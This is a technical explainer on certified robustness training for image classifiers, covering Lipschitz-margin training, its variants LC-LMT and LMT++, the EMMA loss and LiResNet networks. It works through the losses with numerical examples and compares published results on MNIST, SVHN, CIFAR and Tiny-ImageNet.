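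### Scaling the addition for each image

Tsuzuku and colleagues found that training was more stable when they applied the addition only to correctly classified images. They multiply it by a factor α, which is different for each image:

α = M / (√2·c·L), set to 0 if this is negative and to 1 if it is above 1

For a correctly classified image, M/(√2·L) is the certified radius, so α is the fraction of the target radius that is already certified. In the running example, α = 0.354/0.5, or 0.71. Adding 0.71 · 1.414 = 1.0 to the wrong logits gives (3.0, 3.0, 1.5) and a loss of 0.80.

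The exact tie between the top two logits is no coincidence. Whenever α is between 0 and 1, the addition α·√2·c·L equals M, which is just enough to bring the runner-up level with the true class. For this reason the log 2 bound survives:

- If the image is misclassified, α is 0 and the logits stay as they are. A wrong class already has a higher logit than the true one, so the loss is above log 2.
- If the image is classified correctly but falls short of the target, the runner-up ties with the true class, and the loss is at least log 2.
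- If the image meets the target, α is 1 and the loss is the same as before.

The average loss divided by log 2 is therefore still an upper bound on the share of uncertified images. The bound is slightly tighter, because scaling lowers the loss of some images and never raises it.

The effect of α is easy to tabulate for two classes. With L = 2 and c = 0.5, the required margin is 1.414. The pressure on L is the derivative of the loss with respect to L.

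| Margin | α | Loss, full addition | Loss, scaled addition | Pressure on L, full | Pressure on L, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0 | 2.50 | 1.31 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 1.414 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 3.0 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

With the full addition, the loss gradient with respect to L is largest for the images that the network gets most wrong. With the scaled addition, this gradient is zero for misclassified images and largest for images right at the target. The network can therefore learn to classify early in training, before the robustness requirement starts to affect it.

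In *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023) make a similar choice in a different loss. They add a term that rewards a larger certified radius and apply it only to correctly classified images, because a larger radius around a misclassified image would make the wrong prediction harder to change.

Tsuzuku and colleagues do not differentiate α, although it depends on L. They give no reason, but the algebra supplies one. Between 0 and the target, the scaled addition equals F_y − F_r, where r is the runner-up. Substituting this into the loss gives

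ℓ = log(1 + Σ_{i≠y} e^(F_i − F_r))

Neither F_y nor L appears in this formula. If the software differentiated α too, training on an image short of its target would neither raise the true logit nor lower L, so the loss would not encourage certification. Treating α as a constant during each step preserves both effects. In the running example, the derivative of the loss is then −0.55 with respect to the true logit and 0.28 with respect to L.

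The displayed loss is therefore a poor measure of progress for these images, and the certified radii are a better one. In the two-class table, the loss stays at 0.69 while the margin grows from 0.5 to 1.414 and the certified radius nearly triples.

### Raising and varying the target radius

Strong regularization at the start also made training unstable, so Tsuzuku and colleagues begin with a small c and increase it linearly to the target over the first five epochs. The idea comes from learning-rate warm-up, in which the size of the training steps grows gradually. When c is near zero, the loss is close to ordinary cross-entropy and barely penalizes a large L.

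If c rises from about zero to 0.5 over five epochs, it is about 0.1 after the first. The running example, whose radius is 0.354, would meet the current target until midway through the fourth epoch if the network did not change. Until the warm-up ends, the log 2 bound applies only to the current value of c, so a low loss in the second epoch doesn't guarantee certificates at the final radius.

The appendix reports observed benefits from α and the warm-up but gives no measurements comparing training with and without them, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

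The target can also differ between examples. Tsuzuku and colleagues suggest a separate c for each pair of classes, since confusing a person with a cat is worse than confusing two breeds of cat. They also suggest combining LMT with adversarial training and using a smaller c, or zero, for images that are already perturbed. An attacker has already moved these images part of the permitted distance towards the boundary, so requiring the full radius around them would be unreasonable.

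### Why a very large target makes the network constant

Tsuzuku and colleagues note that constant functions become optimal when c is extremely large, so a larger c doesn't always produce a more useful network. They describe LMT as an interpolation between the original network, which is expressive but far from smooth, and a constant function, which is smooth and robust but gives the same output for every input.

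The definition of L is enough to prove this for the loss with the full addition. Take any network and any reference input x₀. The difference F_i − F_y changes by at most √2·L times the distance moved, so for every training image x

F_i(x) − F_y(x) + √2·L·‖x − x₀‖ ≥ F_i(x₀) − F_y(x₀)

Suppose c is at least the distance from x₀ to every training image. Then the inflated difference at each training image x is at least the plain difference at x₀. A constant function that always outputs the logits F(x₀) has Lipschitz constant 0, so LMT adds nothing to its logits. Its loss on each training image is therefore no higher than the network's, so no network can have a lower average loss than the best constant function.

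MNIST images have 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1. If x₀ is uniformly mid-grey, every pixel is within 0.5 of it, so every image is within 0.5·√784 = 14 of it. A target of 14 or more therefore guarantees that a constant function is optimal, and much smaller targets may do so too. With ten equally common classes, the best constant function gives them all the same logit and has a loss of log 10, or 2.30. Raising one logit very slightly would make the function always predict that class, so its certified accuracy would be 10% at every radius.

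Networks can lose useful detail well before they become constant. Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants*, showed this on two moons, a toy dataset of points in two interlocking half-circles. They used the loss of Leino and colleagues, which also demands a margin proportional to the Lipschitz bound. When they set the target radius too high for the data, the decision boundary became almost a straight line, which can't separate the two half-circles. They attribute this to the loss pushing down the Lipschitz constant, which leaves the network too smooth to fit the classes.

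The factor α weakens this pressure. For a correctly classified image that falls short of the target, α·√2·c equals M/L, so its pressure on L is (M/L)·(1 − p_y), and increasing c further doesn't strengthen it. The scaled loss of a correctly classified image is also at most log N, however large c is, so with equally common classes, a network that classifies every training image correctly has an average loss no higher than that of the best constant function. This comparison doesn't show whether training will reach such a network or the constant function, because the updates treat α as fixed and so don't follow the true gradient of the scaled loss.

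## Lipschitz-margin training: estimating the constant and the first results

Lipschitz-margin training (LMT) requires computing L and its gradient with respect to the weights at every weight update. The calculation must be fast because training repeats it thousands of times. The bound must also be reasonably tight, because the required margin is proportional to L and a loose bound may require a larger margin than the network can achieve.

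### Building the bound from its parts

Tsuzuku and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant of each network component and combine the bounds according to how the components connect. Besides the product rule for successive layers and the sum rule for branches, they use a rule for joining two outputs into one longer vector. If the outputs have bounds L₁ and L₂, the joined vector has a bound of √(L₁² + L₂²), because the squared distances add. For example, joining outputs with bounds of 3 and 4 gives a bound of 5.

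Suppose a residual block adds its input to the output of a branch with a Lipschitz bound of 0.5. The block then has a bound of 1.5, and six such blocks in a row have a bound of 1.5⁶, or about 11.4. Parseval networks prevent this growth by replacing the sum with a weighted average. LMT keeps the ordinary sum and relies on the loss to shrink the branches.

Many components have a fixed constant, such as 1 for ReLU and tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid. Averaging non-overlapping 2×2 blocks has a constant of 1/2, because if all four values in a block rise by t, the input moves by 2t but the average by only t.

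Software can differentiate all these rules automatically, so it can treat L as another output of the network. Some components, such as dropout, behave differently during training and testing. For simplicity, Tsuzuku and colleagues always use the test-time version to calculate L.

### Power iteration in a training step

Power iteration approximates v, the unit vector that a weight matrix W stretches most. The length of Wv is the spectral norm of W. The method starts with any vector and repeatedly multiplies it by W, then by Wᵀ, and rescales the result to length 1. The two multiplications scale the vector's component along each principal direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the most-stretched direction gradually dominates.

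If the matrix W has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) and the starting vector is v = (1, 0), then Wv = (3, 4), which has length 5, so the first estimate of the norm is 5. Multiplying (3, 4) by Wᵀ gives (25, 20), and dividing that by its length, 32.02, gives the next v.

| | v | Wv | Estimated norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | (3, 4) | 5 |
| After one step | (0.781, 0.625) | (2.343, 6.247) | 6.6717 |
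| After two steps | (0.716, 0.698) | (2.147, 6.355) | 6.7077 |
| Exact | (0.707, 0.707) | (2.121, 6.364) | 6.7082 |

The squared singular values of this matrix are 45 and 5, so each step shrinks the unwanted component ninefold relative to the wanted one. Convergence is slower when the two largest singular values are close together. All the estimates are below the exact norm, because the matrix cannot stretch a unit vector by more than its norm.

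Tsuzuku and colleagues take only one step per weight update. They keep v from the previous update, which is still a good starting point because the weights have changed little. To compute the gradient of the loss, they then treat v as fixed and differentiate the length of Wv with respect to W.

One step sends a single vector forwards through each layer and back, much as training does with an image. The whole batch shares the resulting bound, so the extra computation is about that of one more image, or less than 1% for a batch of 128. Leino and colleagues later used the same shortcut and computed a true upper bound only after training.

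The same procedure works for convolutions, and they don't have to be written out as matrices. A convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32×32 grid corresponds to a matrix with more than four billion entries, although a 3×3 kernel has only 36,864 weights. If M is that matrix, power iteration requires MᵀMv, which is the gradient of ½‖Mv‖² with respect to v. Ordinary backpropagation computes this gradient directly from the convolution.

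The alternative is the bound behind Parseval networks, which multiplies the spectral norm of the reshaped kernel by the square root of the number of windows that can contain one input value. For a 3×3 kernel that moves one position at a time, this factor is √9, or 3. Tsuzuku and colleagues tightened the count by accounting for the step between windows. For a 4×4 kernel that moves two positions at a time, the factor falls from 4 to 2. But the bound can still be too high by as much as this factor, and these errors multiply across layers. If ten layers each had a bound three times too large, the product would be 59,049 times too large.

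### Batch normalization

At test time, batch normalization multiplies each channel by γ/σ, the learned scale divided by the recorded standard deviation. A tiny constant added to σ² prevents division by zero. The Lipschitz constant of this layer is the largest of these multipliers in absolute value. Multiplying it by the norm of the preceding layer gives a valid but often very loose bound for the two layers together.

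Suppose a layer doubles its first input and multiplies its second by 0.1, so its norm is 2. If the two output channels have standard deviations of 2 and 0.1 and γ is 1, normalization halves the first channel and multiplies the second by 10. Multiplying the separate bounds gives 2 · 10 = 20, but the two operations together leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1.

Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore fold the multipliers into the weights and take the norm of the combined operation. This gives the exact constant of 1 in the example. It also makes the learned scale γ part of L, so the loss penalizes a large γ as well as large weights.

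### The small-network experiment

The 2018 experiments, now of historical interest, show what the new loss changed. The first used a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, which Tsuzuku and colleagues took from Wong and Kolter's *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017). Wong and Kolter had trained it on MNIST. Tsuzuku and colleagues don't name their dataset, but they compare their certificates with Wong and Kolter's MNIST result for the same network and settings. They trained the LMT version for 20 epochs with a target radius of c = 1.

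| Measurement | Ordinary training | LMT |
|---|---|---|
| Median certified radius | 0.012 | 1.02 |
| Lipschitz bound divided by estimated true constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |

The median certified radius grew by a factor of 85. Most of the gain came from the bound, which became about 28 times tighter relative to the estimated true constant. The remaining factor of about three came from a larger margin relative to that constant. LMT therefore made the network somewhat more robust and much easier to certify.

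The value used for the true constant is only an estimate. Tsuzuku and colleagues added random noise with a typical length of about 1 to each image, measured how steeply the network's output changed there, and repeated this 100 times. They used the steepest slope found for any image as the global constant. The output may change more steeply at points they didn't sample, so the two ratios may overstate how loose the bounds were.

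They also attacked the networks with DeepFool, which approximates the classifier by a linear function near the current input and repeatedly steps towards the nearest boundary. The distance to the nearest misclassified input lies between the certified radius and the length of any successful perturbation. For the LMT network, the median ratio of DeepFool's perturbation length to the certified radius was 1.72. The LMT network's median certified radius, 1.02, was slightly larger than the median length of the perturbations that fooled the ordinary network, 0.97.

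The ordinary network's median radius of 0.012 covers changing nine pixels by one step each on the usual 0-to-255 scale. A radius of 1.02 covers changing all 784 pixels by nine steps each. It also rules out every single-pixel attack, because pixel values run from 0 to 1 and so no pixel can change by more than 1. More than half of the test images had this protection.

The comparison with Wong and Kolter depends on how one measures distance. They certified more than 94% of the test images against any change of up to 0.1 per pixel. Their result is stronger by that measure, because a Euclidean radius of 1.02 guarantees only 0.036 per pixel when every pixel can change at once. But their certificate does not cover a change of 0.5 to a single pixel, which the LMT certificate does. Their method was also much slower. They report about five hours for 100 epochs on MNIST, between two and three orders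 of magnitude more than ordinary training.

### The SVHN experiment

For a harder test, Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a 16-layer wide residual network on SVHN, with c = 0.01. They compared it with networks trained with weight decay, the Parseval penalty, and a penalty on the spectral norms. They attacked the networks with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradient-based optimization to look for a small perturbation that changes the prediction, and ran it for 100 iterations from a single starting point.

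| Accuracy on | Weight decay | Parseval network | Spectral norm penalty | LMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 98.31% | 98.30% | 98.27% | 96.38% |
| Attacks of size 0.2 | 72.38% | 71.35% | 73.66% | 86.90% |
| Attacks of size 0.5 | 20.98% | 17.92% | 20.35% | 55.11% |
| Attacks of size 1.0 | 2.02% | 0.94% | 1.39% | 17.69% |

LMT lost about two percentage points of clean accuracy and was far more accurate under attack. The other three methods hardly differed from one another, which suggests that penalizing the weights gave little protection in networks with batch normalization.

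The certificates cover much smaller perturbations. More than half of the test images had a certified radius above 0.029, enough to cover a one-step change to each of 54 of an image's 3,072 colour values. An attack of size 0.5 is about 17 times as large. The 55.11% accuracy at that size shows only that this attack failed on those images, and a longer search with more starting points might have succeeded on many of them. None of the networks trained with the other methods had comparably large certificates.

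In a further experiment, Tsuzuku and colleagues raised c to 0.1 and changed the shortcuts that reduce the image's resolution. The original shortcuts keep one position out of every four before applying a 1×1 convolution, while the new ones average each block of four. Averaging has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, so it halves the shortcut's Lipschitz bound if the weights stay the same. The median certified radius rose above 0.08, but accuracy fell to 86%. Because c and the shortcuts changed together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

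### Why the certified radius can exceed the target

The SVHN network's median radius was nearly three times its target of 0.01. This is possible because the loss keeps rewarding a wider margin after an image reaches the target. With two classes, if training brings the loss down to ℓ, the certified radius is

R = c − log(e^ℓ − 1) / (√2·L)

For a loss of 0.01, the logarithm is about −4.6, so the radius exceeds the target by 4.6/(√2·L), or 0.016 if L is 200. With a target of c = 0.01, the image's radius is then 0.026, and most of that comes from ordinary cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the margin widens. At c = 1, the same addition would hardly matter.

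The median radius on test images can also fall short of the target. The median almost equaled the target in the small-network experiment. For SVHN with c = 0.1, Tsuzuku and colleagues report only that the median was above 0.08, so it may have fallen short.

### The reviews and a later comparison

Two of the three reviewers at NeurIPS, which published the paper by Tsuzuku and colleagues, were favourable. One of the third reviewer's two concerns was that requiring the same prediction everywhere within a fixed radius is a very strong condition that may conflict with many real applications. Setting c separately for each pair of classes would partly address this, although a network may still need different radii for images of the same class.

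The same reviewer found the experiments unconvincing because they lacked comparisons with existing methods. The SVHN table includes three alternatives, but none trains for a certificate. The comparison with Wong and Kolter uses their published figure for a different measure of distance, so it doesn't show how LMT would rank on certified accuracy at the same Euclidean radius.

*Lipschitz-Certifiable Training with a Tight Outer Bound* (Lee, Lee and Park, 2020) includes such a comparison. In the table, CAP is a later version of Wong and Kolter's method, and BCP is Lee, Lee and Park's own.

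| Measure | LMT | CAP | BCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 86.48% | 88.39% | 92.54% |
| Accuracy under PGD attack | 53.56% | 62.25% | 66.23% |
| Certified accuracy | 40.55% | 43.95% | 48.20% |

These figures are very probably for MNIST at a radius of 1.58, because Leino and colleagues list almost identical values for BCP in that setting. LMT came last on all three measures. Lee and colleagues argue that a global Lipschitz constant overestimates how far the logits can move, and that the resulting penalty limits what the network can express. BCP also tracks the range of values each unit can take near a given input, and uses these ranges to rule out some movements that the global constant allows.

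Later results on the same benchmark weaken the argument that LMT's low score shows global bounds to be inherently too weak. In 2021, Leino and colleagues reached 62.8% certified accuracy on MNIST at a radius of 1.58, using a global bound and power iteration. Their network also replaced ReLU with an activation that sorts values in pairs, which they found helped substantially. In 2023, Fazlyab and colleagues reported a further improvement of 7.5% by bounding the constant more tightly. Neither result came from changing the loss alone.

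### Over-regularization and LC-LMT

Ono and colleagues attributed LMT's slow start on MNIST to over-regularization, with an added margin so large that training can hardly make progress on classification. Their variant, low-cost Lipschitz margin training (LC-LMT), adds the margin only to the runner-up. They reasoned that this can push the true class down by at most one place in the ranking of logits, whereas LMT can push it from first place to last. They left a theoretical analysis to future work.

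The gradients at the start of training support their explanation. Suppose the ten logits are still equal. The derivative of the loss with respect to L is then √2·c times the total probability of the inflated classes, which are all nine wrong classes in LMT but only one in LC-LMT.

| Added margin, √2·c·L | Probability of inflated classes, LMT | LC-LMT |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.994 | 0.69 |
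| 1 | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.11 |

Both methods put strong downward pressure on L when the added margin is large. As L falls, this pressure fades quickly in LC-LMT, but in LMT it stays above 90% of its maximum until the network begins to separate the classes. LMT can therefore keep lowering L before the network has learned anything. The factor α prevents this in another way, but Ono and colleagues' printed version of LMT lacks it, so their comparison may overstate the problem.

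The early success of LC-LMT on MNIST concerned the average margin, which can meet the requirement even when most images do not. For example, if the required margin is 1.4 and three images have margins of 0.2, 0.2 and 3.8, the average is 1.4 but only one image is certified.

Ono and colleagues then ran the Carlini–Wagner attack with 100 iterations. For perturbations shorter than 1, LC-LMT networks were about as accurate on MNIST as an ordinary network. LMT also did well with a target of 0.2, but with a target of 0.5 it could not classify the images at all. For longer perturbations, LC-LMT networks with larger targets were more accurate. Even the one with a target of 10 worked as a classifier, although its certificates fell short of that radius.

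The difference was also large on SVHN. With a target of 1.0, test accuracy was 91.2% for LC-LMT and 70.0% for LMT, compared with 97.5% for ordinary training. LMT's accuracy on the training images was only 33.5%, so the network was underfitting. Ono and colleagues don't explain why it did so much better on the test images.

They did not report certified accuracy for either method. LC-LMT clearly kept more clean accuracy and often resisted this attack better, but it may have certified fewer images at some radii. A weaker penalty on L makes a network easier to train but can leave a larger L in the denominator of the certified radius.

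LC-LMT changes which wrong classes receive the margin, but the amount is still √2·c·L whichever class is the runner-up. Tsuzuku and colleagues had also described a variant, LMT++, which adds c·K_yi to the logit of each wrong class i, where K_yi is the class-pair bound, so the margin is smaller between classes whose last-layer weights are similar. However, the certifier has to store a bound for every pair of classes or recompute the bounds for each input, so Tsuzuku and colleagues suggested the single constant for devices with little memory.

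## EMMA: a separate margin for each wrong class

Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) proposed Efficient Margin Maximization (EMMA) in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*. This loss adds a different margin to each wrong logit. Like LMT++, it uses the class-pair bounds K_yi, but if a wrong logit is below the true class's logit, EMMA never raises it above that logit.

EMMA replaced the loss used in the globally robust (GloRo) networks of Leino and colleagues. A GloRo network has an extra class, ⊥, whose logit equals the highest inflated logit among the competitors: F_⊥ = max_{i≠j} (F_i + ε·K_ji), where j is the class with the highest plain logit. If ⊥ has the highest logit of all, the network has no certificate for that input and abstains. Training applies ordinary cross-entropy to all the classes including ⊥, which is never the correct label. In the running example, K_yi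 is √2·2 = 2.83 for both wrong classes. With ε = 0.5, the logit of ⊥ is 2.0 + 1.414 = 3.41, which is above the true class's 3.0, and the loss is 1.09.

### Changes of runner-up class

The logit of ⊥ depends on only one wrong class at a time. Suppose the logits are (3.0, 2.0, 1.9), with the same bounds and target radius. The second class sets the logit of ⊥, and the derivative of the GloRo loss is 0.59 with respect to the second logit and 0.10 with respect to the third. Training therefore pushes the second class down nearly six times as hard as the third, although their logits differ by only 0.1. After the update, the third class may be the runner-up and receive most of the next push while the second drifts back up, which Hu and colleagues compare to a game of whack-a-mole.

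To measure how often the runner-up class changes, the researchers recorded it for each training image in every epoch. During the first 100 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, more than 30% of the images had a different runner-up from the epoch before. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, about 10% did. The researchers think these changes make training less efficient at best, and at worst stop progress because one epoch undoes the gains of another.

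In this measurement, the runner-up changes more often when there are more classes, but this does not prove that training has wasted effort. With 200 classes, several wrong logits can be nearly equal, so a tiny change is enough to reorder them. Hu and colleagues also do not report the same count for a network trained with EMMA. The main evidence for the new loss is therefore the certified accuracy it produces.

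### The loss in full

EMMA first computes the radius at which the network already certifies the true class y against each wrong class i:

κ_i = (F_y − F_i) / K_yi

It then limits this radius to the range from 0 to the target ε:

ε_i = min(max(κ_i, 0), ε)

Finally, it adds ε_i·K_yi to the logit of class i and applies cross-entropy:

ℓ = −log[ e^(F_y) / (e^(F_y) + Σ_{i≠y} e^(F_i + ε_i·K_yi)) ]

In the running example, the network certifies the true class at radius 1.0/2.83 = 0.354 against the second class and 2.5/2.83 = 0.884 against the third. The radius against the third class is above the target ε = 0.5, so EMMA reduces it to 0.5. EMMA then adds 0.354 · 2.83 = 1.0 to the second logit and 0.5 · 2.83 = 1.41 to the third. The inflated logits are (3.0, 3.0, 1.91), and the loss is 0.85.

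EMMA's original definition computes a separate added margin for every wrong class. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, also describe EMMA as adjusting all the wrong logits. Brau and colleagues instead describe the added margin as depending on the runner-up class.

At test time, Hu and colleagues certify inputs with the logit of ⊥, as in an ordinary GloRo network.

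### Three cases for each wrong class

The limits on ε_i produce three cases, depending on the gap between the true class and class i.

| Gap F_y − F_i | Radius used, ε_i | Inflated logit of class i |
|---|---|---|
| Negative: class i outranks the true class | 0 | F_i, unchanged |
| From 0 to ε·K_yi: correct order, but not certified at ε | κ_i | F_y, a tie with the true class |
| Above ε·K_yi: certified at ε | ε | F_i + ε·K_yi, still below F_y |

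In the first case, the loss treats class i as ordinary cross-entropy would, so training concentrates on ranking the true class above class i. In the second, the inflated logit of class i equals that of the true class, whatever the original gap. In the third, the loss adds the full margin. Widening the gap further then reduces the loss by less and less, and images that still fall short of the margin have more influence on the weights.

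The cases apply to pairs of classes, so one image can involve all three. For a photograph of a cat, the "dog" logit might be higher than the "cat" logit, the "fox" logit slightly lower, and the "lorry" logit far lower. EMMA would add nothing to the dog logit, just enough to the fox logit to make it equal to the cat logit, and the full margin to the lorry logit.

The class-pair bound can determine whether an input is certified. If the last-layer weights of the first two classes in the running example were more alike, K_yi for that pair might be 1.5 instead of 2.83. The margin required at radius 0.5 would then fall from 1.41 to 0.75, and the existing gap of 1.0 would be enough to certify the input.

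The software must treat ε_i as a constant when it differentiates the loss. Otherwise, in the second case, F_i + ε_i·K_yi would reduce to F_y, and class i would drop out of the gradient. α scaling in Lipschitz-margin training needs the same precaution, but omitting it does more harm here, because an image that was correctly classified but not certified against any wrong class would have a constant loss of log N, where N is the number of classes, and would contribute no gradient.

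With ε_i held constant, the loss has the same derivative with respect to each tied wrong logit, regardless of which class is the runner-up. For the logits (3.0, 2.0, 1.9), the margins raise both wrong logits to 3.0, so each class has a probability of one third. The derivative with respect to each wrong logit is 0.33, compared with 0.59 and 0.10 under the GloRo loss.

### What a low loss guarantees

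As with Lipschitz-margin training, an image that is not certified at ε has a loss of at least log 2, so the average loss still limits the share of uncertified training images. Rewriting the loss as

ℓ = log(1 + Σ_{i≠y} e^(F_i + ε_i·K_yi − F_y))

shows why. After the addition, any wrong class that the network fails to certify against ties with the true class or outranks it, and so contributes at least 1 to the sum.

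By the same argument, if the network fails to certify the true class against k wrong classes, each of them adds at least 1 to the sum inside the logarithm, so the loss is at least log(1 + k). A Tiny-ImageNet image with 20 such classes has a loss of at least log 21, or 3.04. The loss can fall below log 2 only if the network certifies the true class against all 20.

α scaling does not count competitors in this way, because it adds the same amount to every wrong logit. If all the class-pair bounds are equal, this common amount is the smallest of EMMA's additions, because the runner-up has the smallest gap. In the running example, α scaling adds 1.0 to both wrong logits. EMMA adds 1.41 to the third class, which has enough of a gap to meet the full requirement. With equal bounds, the EMMA loss is never below the α-scaled loss and never above the loss with the full addition. With only two classes,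 EMMA and α scaling are identical.

As with α scaling, the displayed loss is a poor measure of progress on uncertified images because a tied class adds the same amount to the loss no matter how wide its gap has become.

### Pressure on the Lipschitz bound

The derivative of the loss with respect to K_yi is ε_i·p_i, where p_i is the softmax probability of class i computed from the inflated logits. A wrong class that outranks the true class has ε_i = 0, so it contributes no direct gradient to the Lipschitz bound. If every wrong class outranks the true one, the image contributes no such gradient.

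Hu and colleagues write in an appendix that the radius is 0 whenever the network mislabels the input, but their formula makes it 0 only for the classes that outrank the true one. Suppose the second class in the running example were the true class. Its logit of 2.0 is below the first class's 3.0, so the image is misclassified, but it is far enough above the third class's 0.5 to be certified against that class at radius 0.5. EMMA adds nothing to the first class's logit and 1.41 to the third's.

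The table compares three ways of setting the addition, with L = 2 and a target of 0.5. Pressure on L is the derivative of the loss with respect to L, where K_yi = √2·L.

| Method | Loss, correct image | Pressure on L | Loss, misclassified image | Pressure on L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full addition | 1.05 | 0.46 | 2.57 | 0.65 |
| α scaling | 0.80 | 0.28 | 1.37 | 0 |
| EMMA | 0.85 | 0.32 | 1.53 | 0.14 |

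A misclassified image still affects the bound through the classes ranked below the true one, but usually only modestly. After the margin is added, each of these classes can at most tie with the true class, so its probability is at most p_y, which is small when the network strongly prefers a wrong class.

At the start of training, all the logits are nearly equal, so the gaps and the additions are both close to zero, whatever the value of L. EMMA therefore begins almost as ordinary cross-entropy, and the robustness requirement takes effect as the network learns to separate the classes. The full addition, by contrast, puts the most pressure on L at the start of training.

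EMMA starts more gently, but it does less to limit the scale of the logits. In the running example, multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 10 multiplies the gaps and the class-pair bounds by 10, so the certified radii stay the same. The runner-up still ties with the true class and the third class's contribution almost vanishes, so the EMMA loss falls from 0.85 to 0.69 although the image is no more robust. With the full addition, the same change would raise the loss from 1.05 to 4.16. Under EMMA, such scaling can raise the loss only when a wrong class outranks the true one.

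### Raising the target during training

Hu and colleagues also varied the target radius, ε, in the loss during training. They tested their networks at a radius of 36/255, or 0.141. In training, ε started at one tenth of that value, rose linearly to twice that value by the halfway point, and then stayed constant. For the 800-epoch runs on CIFAR and Tiny-ImageNet, ε therefore rose from 0.014 to 0.282 over the first 400 epochs.

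The schedule caps the requirement for all images, and κ_i adjusts it for each pair of classes. A training image certified at 0.141 would still fall short of the final target of 0.282, so the loss would keep pushing down the logits of close competing classes. This leaves some room for test images to have smaller margins than training images.

To test whether adjusting the margin for each class matters, Hu and colleagues also tried adding the full ε·K_yi to every wrong logit, as in LMT++. This regularized the network more strongly, so they had to weaken the data augmentation or reduce the training radius to avoid underfitting. The resulting networks tended to overfit, with a notably larger gap between clean and certified accuracy, and performed worse overall than networks trained with EMMA. These results are consistent with the gradients, but Hu and colleagues report no numbers for them, so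 the size of EMMA's benefit is unknown.

### The effect of the loss alone

The main comparison uses the TRADES version of the GloRo loss, which Leino and colleagues had found to give better certified accuracy than plain cross-entropy with ⊥. This loss is the sum of two terms. The first, cross-entropy on the plain logits, rewards correct predictions. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs with and without ⊥, multiplied by a weight λ. The divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and this term rewards predictions that the network can certify.

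Hu and colleagues trained a plain convolutional network (ConvNet) and their new linear residual network (LiResNet) with each loss. Both networks had 12 blocks of 256 channels. The results are averages over five runs, with certified accuracy measured at radius 36/255.

| Dataset and network | Clean, TRADES | Clean, EMMA | Certified, TRADES | Certified, EMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 71.7% | 72.5% | 58.8% | 59.2% |
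| CIFAR-10, LiResNet | 79.6% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ConvNet | 53.4% | 50.6% | 34.0% | 35.0% |
| CIFAR-100, LiResNet | 57.8% | 54.2% | 37.3% | 37.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ConvNet | 42.2% | 40.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, LiResNet | 45.8% | 43.6% | 28.8% | 30.0% |

EMMA raised certified accuracy in all six comparisons, by 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points. Another table in the same paper gives 30.3% for the last entry, which would make the largest gain 1.5 points. Without a measure of variation between runs, the smallest gains could be due to chance.

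Hu and colleagues conclude that the benefit becomes clear as the number of classes grows from 10 to 200, as their diagnosis predicts. The LiResNet results follow this pattern, but the ConvNet gained more on CIFAR-100 than on Tiny-ImageNet. The datasets also differ in other ways, including image size and difficulty.

EMMA lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 to 3.6 points on the two datasets with many classes, but it certified a larger share of the images it classified correctly. For the LiResNet on CIFAR-100, that share rose from 65% to 70%. The weight λ in the TRADES loss also balances clean accuracy against certification, so training with several values of λ would better test whether EMMA improves this trade-off or only moves to a different point on it.

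### The effect of the new residual blocks

For a conventional residual block x + g(x), where g is a small network, the sum rule gives a Lipschitz bound of 1 plus the bound for g. This bound is exact only if x and g(x) can point in the same direction when g stretches its input most, which is unlikely in high dimensions. If g(x) = −0.5x, for example, the block halves its input, so its true Lipschitz constant is 0.5, but the sum rule gives 1.5.

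LiResNet replaces g with a single convolution. The sum x + Conv(x) is then also a convolution, with 1 added to the central weight that connects each channel to itself. Power iteration can estimate the norm of this combined operation directly, so the block doesn't need the sum rule. The activation, which sorts values in pairs, comes after the addition.

With EMMA as the loss throughout, Hu and colleagues compared the three kinds of network at different depths on CIFAR-10.

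| Blocks | ConvNet | Conventional residual network | LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
| 18 | did not converge | 60.1% | 66.6% |

At 12 blocks, the LiResNet certified 7.1 points more than the ConvNet. This exaggerates the advantage of the new blocks, because the ConvNet did better with six blocks than with 12. When each architecture is compared at its best, the LiResNet leads by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on CIFAR-100. Both differences are larger than the gains from changing the loss to EMMA on the same dataset, although the two are close on CIFAR-100.

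### The headline results

The paper's best-known figures also depend on wider networks and more training images. Certified accuracy at 36/255 rose as follows, starting with the 12-block LiResNet trained with the old loss.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 256 channels, TRADES | 66.2% | 37.3% | 28.8% |
| With EMMA | 66.3% | 37.8% | 30.0% |
| With 512 channels | 66.9% | 38.3% | 30.6% |
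| With generated images | 70.1% | 41.5% | 33.6% |

The last step used diffusion models, which learn to generate new images resembling their training data. Hu and colleagues trained one on each dataset's training images, used it to generate a million labelled images, and filled half of each training batch with them. This raised certified accuracy by about three points on every dataset, considerably more than EMMA did.

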